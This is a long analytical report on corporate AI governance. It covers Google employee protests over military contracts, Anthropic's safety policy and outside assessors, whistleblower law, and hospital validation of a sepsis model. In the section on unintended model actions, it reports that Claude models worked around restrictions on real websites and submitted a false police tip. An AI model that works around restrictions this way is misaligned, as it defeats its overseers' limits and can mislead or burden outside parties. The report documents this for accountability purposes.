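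Google staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology. Their letter appears in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the reporting, *'The business of war'*, dozens of senior engineers signed, and Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, defended the contract at a company-wide meeting. The petition eventually had more than 4,600 signatures, according to TechSpot.

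Some of the objectors resigned in May. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who supported them, cited a report of more than a dozen resignations, while Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave the number as "dozens". Around the start of June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its AI principles (AFP, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2018).

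The protest ended Google's part in Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, which puts the contract's value to Google at only a few million dollars. Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

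### How Google applied its principles

The principles Google published in June 2018 listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI the company would not design or deploy. One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone do so. Another was surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

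The words "principal purpose" left the pledge open to broad interpretation. It might not even have ruled out Maven, because Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort video. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai also did not specify how the company would be accountable for following the principles.

By the end of 2018 Google had a review process in which a central team made the first assessment, senior specialists advised on harder cases, and a council of senior executives settled the hardest. Under the principles, reviewers were to consider how close a technology was to a harmful use, how widely available it already was, how large its effects might be, and whether Google was selling a general tool or building something to order. A standard email service for an army would pass much more easily than custom software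 for steering armed drones.

In 2018 Google held back a general-purpose facial recognition service because it had not resolved concerns about misuse. Reuters reported that in 2020 Google's cloud division refused to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, because the software might repeat racial and gender bias. Google gave up possible sales in both cases, so the reviews had some effect. But executives had the final say and could also change the principles.

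### Gebru, Mitchell and the Nimbus protests

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's research team on ethical AI. In 2020, Gebru was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. Her managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it, saying that it ignored relevant research. She replied that she would arrange a leaving date unless Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had reviewed the paper and how. Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned, and *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes Google as firing her.

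Whichever word is right, she had risked her job to get an explanation, and Google chose to lose her rather than give one. The paper still came out in 2021.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company in breach of its security rules. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality at Google and about its treatment of Gebru. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders can't tell whether Google would have treated a less critical employee the same way.

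The largest group of dismissals came in April 2024, over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said protesters had stopped colleagues from working, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part in the sit-ins. Google kept the contract, which it said was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work.

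### What makes it possible to object

Willingness to risk one's job depends a lot on circumstances. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people. The study cannot show how common such concerns are, because the researchers recruited people who had them, but it is much better evidence of what happened when people acted on them. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time.

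Savings made a great difference. One engineer could afford to leave because he had life insurance money from his father's death. Another knew that his parents would not let him become homeless. An interviewee said that people with dependants or medical conditions could talk themselves into believing they had no choice. He also described Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, who must find another job very quickly or leave the country if they lose theirs.

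Seniority helped people move to a different project, though the original project usually continued without them. Colleagues helped too, and one employee used the company directory to find others with similar worries and started a discussion group. But some people found it harder to object to a friendly boss, and one interviewee thought working remotely had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

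A resignation had the most effect when the person was hard to replace. One man was the only serious software developer on a project to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt, and he doubted that his colleagues could finish it without him. Another man refused a contract, but the company hired somebody else, and he wished he had accepted the work and done it badly.

The objection's chances also depended on how much of the business it threatened. When an engineer found an error in safety simulations for cranes, his company investigated at once. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to payday loans, since he expected the founders to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess." Google's situation was closer to the crane company's, because it made most of its money from advertising and could easily do without Maven.

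While recruiting for the survey, Widder wrote in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) that engineers with concerns could find other work with little or no loss of pay. The replies showed that this was true of only some of them. A 2024 survey of 421 developers found that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most engineers said they would turn a blind eye if placed in a compromising position, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

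### The end of the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passage that ruled out weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". He told Axios that the company's values had not changed and that "the benefits have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025).

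Google had already applied almost the same test in 2018 to any technology that might cause harm. The bans on weapons and surveillance were in addition to that test, and applied however large the benefits seemed. Suppose reviewers considered a targeting system that they thought would save 100 soldiers and wrongly kill 10 civilians. They had to refuse it under the old principles, but under the new ones they could approve it if they judged the benefit large enough, and they would be judging with a customer waiting. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but its policy does seem to have changed.

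Google had already begun returning to military work by December 2022, when it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service that runs on Google's Gemini models. The next month Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice president, told staff that the company was "leaning more" into national security work, TechSpot reported.

### The drone contest and the classified agreement

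Google still refused some military work. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal had been among those selected. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson also said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

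If the ethics review was the real reason Google withdrew its drone swarm bid, it did what release reviews are supposed to do, even though there was no pledge to enforce. SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* places the withdrawal after an open letter from staff, but the letter dates from late April, more than two months after the withdrawal.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent those months trying to prevent a broader agreement. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), is partisan but detailed. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but might care about losing ten people it could hardly replace, or even one. He focused on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues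 signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose the deal.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a body that would review military contracts. The body would have seven seats, two of them for the cloud division, and could delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but would have to tell AI staff that they had done so in a yearly report. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal. Turner never received their assessment.

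The campaign may have had some effect on the Pentagon. In March, Dean and other Google employees supported Anthropic in court after the Pentagon penalised the company for refusing similar terms. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that this support and Google's retreat in 2018 made some officials fear that Google might back out again.

Senior managers kept telling staff that Google would not agree to the Pentagon's terms, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that on Monday 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, publicly asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in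 Classified Military Work* (2026).

The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but does not define "appropriate". The Next Web and Turner both regard the wording as advisory. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google cannot veto a use and must adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

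The employees' main argument was that Google would not see how Gemini was used on classified networks, because those networks have no connection to the public internet. On an ordinary Google server, the company could in principle detect and stop a commander's request to rank possible targets. A reviewer could judge the drone contest from its description, since the Pentagon wanted software that would affect "lethality", but nobody at Google can review a use that the customer chooses later and keeps secret.

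The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

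### Resignations and a union

Turner left over the deal, as did René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported Mayrhofer's resignation in June. Dean left in August to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

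In October two more DeepMind employees, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over military work. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, quotes Kirsch as saying that Google seems to know little about how the Pentagon uses its AI. Liguori spoke even though, she said, her contract in principle forbids her to criticise Google for life. She said people there feared for their careers. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict rules against retaliation.

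Other employees in Britain are trying to gain power without leaving. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. A union official said management had treated the matter as "box-ticking", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. Google has also agreed to let recruiters from another union, Prospect, into its British offices after a change in the law (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

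*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. One engineer who responded to Widder and colleagues already had something similar, at a company where nobody had to work on software for military use. Such a right would protect people who now depend on savings or an understanding boss when they refuse. It would not stop a project that enough of their colleagues were willing to do, and few employees need to agree to new work for the Pentagon to use a model that Google has already built.

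### Should employees decide?

In a democracy the government answers to voters for defence policy, but Google's engineers are unelected, and those who sign a petition may not represent even their own colleagues. Hassabis told staff in January that he was comfortable with Google helping elected governments defend against threats such as cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens, according to TechSpot. A blanket refusal can also block good uses. Turner signed the April letter although he thought "no classified contracts" was the wrong line, and his own proposal would have allowed missile defence.

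But a company does not decide defence policy by declining a contract. The Pentagon found another supplier for Maven, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms before Google did. Neither Google's executives nor its engineers are elected, so the practical question is which employees get a say in what the company sells. The objection would be stronger if staff at every capable supplier refused together, because they could then block a lawful purchase by an elected government.

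Employees' best claim to be heard is that they know the technology. In the April letter, they argued that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), a study of 150 collective actions by technology workers, presents such action as a counterweight to a company's wish for growth and profit. This is a good reason to let staff expose a broken promise and to give them honest answers about a deal, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision. Between 2018 and 2025, staff could also demand that Google keep its written pledge on weapons, which required no special authority over defence.

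### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

The percentages below use a workforce of about 85,000 in early 2018 and 190,000 at the end of 2025 for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Google faced | Whether to renew a small contract | Whether to extend its work for the Pentagon |
| Signatures on the main letter | More than 4,600 (about 5% of staff) | More than 600 (about 0.3%) |
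| Time between the letter and the decision | About two months | Hours |
| Publicly reported resignations | At least a dozen, before the decision | At least four, after the signing |
| Written ban on weapons | Not yet written | Removed the year before |

The best-documented difference from 2018 is that Google's leaders had committed themselves to military work well before the 2026 protest. They had competed for Pentagon contracts, removed the pledge on weapons and told staff to expect more military work. After the protest, they told employees in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military (Fortune, 2026). They had also defended Maven in 2018, but they had far fewer military commitments to reverse then.

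The 2026 protest was also much smaller and later. Its size may understate the opposition, since the organisers had less time to collect names and staff had been objecting internally since February. About a third of the signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, and others may well have chosen not to sign for the same reason. The 2024 dismissals probably contributed to that fear.

The Maven protesters won before Google had a written ban, and the ban was part of what they won, so its later absence explains less than one might expect. Removing it did take away an argument that later objectors could have used and a rule that reviewers would have had to apply.

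The government also applied pressure. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and its treatment of Anthropic showed that refusing could be expensive. Turner suspects that fear of the administration kept many senior people quiet. No public evidence shows that this fear determined the decision of Google's executives, who had wanted more of this work before the dispute with Anthropic came to a head.

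Current and former employees told Fortune that technology workers have lost the leverage they had in 2018. A weaker job market could explain that for ordinary engineers, but it could hardly explain it for the most sought-after researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, announced that he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) calls this competition a talent war. Researchers like them could have tested Turner's theory that a few irreplaceable employees can stop a deal, but there is no public record of any of them threatening to leave before Google signed.

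## Anthropic: a safety policy, internal reporting and outside assessors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused the kind of Pentagon terms that Google later accepted. In the same week of February 2026, it dropped its best-known safety promise, to stop building more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. The same leaders made both decisions, so Anthropic is a useful case for studying why a company keeps some commitments and drops others.

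### Who decides under the safety policy

The promise came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or sabotages the company training it. The current version, 3.4, dates from July 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of putting it into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

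Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report. Its experts describe what the models can do, which safeguards apply, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the argument. The report and their criticisms go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

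The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway.

This account of who makes the final decision is clearer than Microsoft's. But the procedure does not cover what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree. The officer also interprets the rules, approves decisions under them and receives complaints about breaches, so a complaint could easily concern the officer's own decision.

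Anthropic has partly dealt with this. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously and can send the report to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. AIWI, which analysed the reporting rules, points out that they cover only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leave other misconduct to separate policies.

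Employees also need to know enough to notice a breach. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report. Before July, everyone with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. The group is still large, but employees outside it can't object to passages they haven't seen.

About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. An internal review in 2024 found the kind of problem such a check can catch. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged the risk minimal. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought rushed tests were worse. This may have been sensible,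 but it relaxed a deadline the company had missed.

### The end of the promise to pause

The first policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have those safeguards ready in time.

| Version | Main change |
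|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise remains, but the tests and the required safeguards become more flexible |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public goals, Risk Reports and promises that depend on competitors replace the promise to pause |
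| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees see the complete Risk Reports, and Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from the public version |

Anthropic first used the stricter safeguards in May 2025, the same month it eased the security standard. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to make much difference to the risk.

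To meet the policy's stricter standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy made such safeguards a requirement for launching a model. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can at least test whether the classifiers work.

When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic gave three main reasons for no longer promising to pause alone. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such a study ends, more powerful models exist. Second, governments had done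 less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest standards. The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for a model "currently not possible".

The new policy adds the argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may become more dangerous.

An example with invented figures shows the assumptions behind this argument. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build the decisive model. The chance of catastrophe is 1% if the careful company builds it and 3% if the careless one does, which makes the overall risk 2%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 3%, so it should stay in.

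But suppose the careless company cuts corners mainly because it has a rival, and would create a risk of only 2% on its own. If the careful company drops out, the overall risk then stays at 2%. If the careful company has overestimated its own safety and its risk is really 2%, staying in the race raises the overall risk to 2.5%. Anthropic's argument therefore works only if the company is safer than its competitors and doesn't make them much more reckless, and it is badly placed to judge whether either is true.

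Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise applies if a single careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

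The new safety goals are also not binding, although Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

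Amodei refused publicly the day before the deadline. He argued that today's models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but did not rule out such weapons permanently. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. The label could force other military contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Hegseth had threatened this beforehand, so Anthropic knew it could lose much more than one contract by refusing.

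The company sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. At that point, Anthropic could work with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

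### Why one commitment held

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons were already in force, and the Pentagon needed the company's consent to remove them, so Anthropic could keep that commitment by refusing. To keep its promise to pause, however, it would have had to act by stopping its own work. It had made that promise to the public, who had no way to enforce it, and its own board could change the policy.

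The limits were also much clearer than a promise to pause at a certain level of capability. A contract either permits mass surveillance or does not, even if people can argue about what the term covers. A promise to pause is much weaker if nobody can tell whether a model has reached the specified level.

Cost probably mattered as well. In February Anthropic reported annualized sales of about $14 billion, so the whole contract was worth about 1.4% of a year's sales. The supply-chain designation threatened more than the contract, but a pause of unknown length would have threatened the entire business.

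These explanations are based on only two decisions, and the comparison is a little unfair. Anthropic kept its limits on military use after the government had threatened it, but it gave up the promise to pause before keeping it became difficult. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers continued, had "not yet arisen". Nobody knows whether it would have paused if the old policy had required it to. Its refusal to drop the military limits may not last forever either, since Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons depends on how reliable the models are.

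### What one employee can report

An employee who thinks a Risk Report is misleading may not trust a reporting channel run by the company that wrote the report. Until 2024, some people in the industry could not speak freely even after leaving their companies.

In May that year, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were a large part of their wealth. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

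In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to set up anonymous ways to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes failed.

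That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put clauses similar to OpenAI's in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Its current policy rules out any clause that could discourage current or former employees from raising such concerns publicly.

Legal protection has grown since then. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The danger need not involve anything illegal, which addresses one of the letter's main complaints. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also have an anonymous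 internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which concerns suspected violations of law. SB 53 also does not give employees a right to go to the press.

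European rules are broader in this respect. From August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers workers in general, as well as contractors and former employees. They can go straight to the authorities, and they can go public if the authorities don't take appropriate action in time or if the public is in imminent danger. But the directive only covers reports of breaches of the law, and it is doubtful how much it would help someone who works in San Francisco.

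Anthropic meets its obligations under SB 53 through a compliance document separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who discovers that the company has broken a rule found only in the policy may therefore have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate.

### Six assessors inside the company

Outside assessors do not depend on the company for their careers the way employees do. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

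Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires assessors to be expert and independent, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the METR employees' conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

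METR's first long assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

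METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the report opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose the fact that Anthropic had made redactions.

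That right is valuable because readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed. A company's trade secrets and the evidence about its risks can also be the same information. For example, a new training method that doubles the speed of research would interest competitors and assessors for the same reason.

Anthropic's August Risk Report shows what private access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the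 company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because one of the policy's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, outside review becomes compulsory for any Risk Report that leaves out important information. Anthropic makes that decision itself, and it revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. It had good reason to find the threshold difficult, because METR's best estimate of the increase on one index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even an honest and well-informed judge could not have been sure whether the threshold had been crossed.

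METR has disagreed with parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated R&D in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and too vague. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

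SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks financial auditors with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. METR's published criticisms are a fair answer to the suspicion that it will simply approve what Anthropic does, but they do not address Gyges's point that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR also has no power to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

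### How OpenAI's arrangement compares

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Four organisations may notice more problems than one would, and a company would find it harder to dismiss a problem that several of them reported. But an agreed scope can keep an assessor from finding a problem nobody expected. Anthropic works with other assessors, including SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. The comparison will be more useful once OpenAI's assessors have published enough for outsiders to see how much the company removes from their reports.

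Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant influence over what assessors could publish, although their leaders had publicly promised assessors editorial freedom. The companies worried that an assessor working inside one laboratory might carry its secrets to another. One proposal was for company staff to watch the assessors at work, which would make it harder for employees to tell them anything in confidence.

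### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a failure that had gone unnoticed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

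Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes it much harder for the same thing to happen in another test. The drawback is that a model that has never used the real internet in a test may behave differently when customers give it access.

A good channel for complaints could not have prevented the delay, because employees can only report what they have noticed. A false tip to the police also might not count as a breach of a policy on catastrophic risk, although a model that works around restrictions is a warning about more serious misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's published goals might have helped more. The company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. If those records include test runs, Anthropic could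 check whether the search would have found the July tip, and how quickly.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to give up its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

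Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic, and some of them argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. In the invented example of two companies, these critics would say the careful one is making its rival more reckless.

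Amodei gave his fullest answer on 30 November, in an essay that also proposed new laws. He defended the view that a safety-minded company at the front of the field can raise everyone's standards, and said that stopping AI development altogether would be neither realistic nor desirable. But he agreed that the field needed to slow down, and announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

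Reports differ on what Anthropic is delaying. Nolan describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. Delaying release protects the public but still lets the company use a new model internally, where it could help build the next one. Delaying training also postpones the risk from that internal use.

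Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. This responds directly to the critics' main worry, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone.

The delay weakens one argument for dropping the old promise. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so a short pause did not frighten investors. Other news may have contributed to the rise, and investors might react very differently to a six-month pause.

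Amodei described the decision as proactive and said no safety or security incident had triggered it. The essay appeared less than two weeks after the statement. Criticism may have influenced its timing or contents, but no public evidence shows whether it did. The published policy did not clearly require the delay. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". For now, Anthropic is relying on its own willingness to do so. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January. METR cannot require him to extend it.

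## Hospitals: checking AI after it has been bought

When a hospital buys AI software, the developer has already tested it, usually on other hospitals' patients, and the results may not hold at the new site. A university hospital treats more complicated cases than a community hospital, one laboratory returns blood tests sooner than another, and doctors differ in what they order and when they record it. The software was trained on the patients and routines of other hospitals, so it can be less accurate at a new one even though the code is the same.

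The hospital therefore has to do some of its own testing, much as Microsoft's teams must under its rules when they adopt another company's AI. The best-known example is a program that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives.

### The sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Epic, which sells electronic patient record software to American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 minutes, and alerts the staff when the score is high.

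*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 843 of those cases in advance, a sensitivity (the share of real cases that it catches) of 33%.

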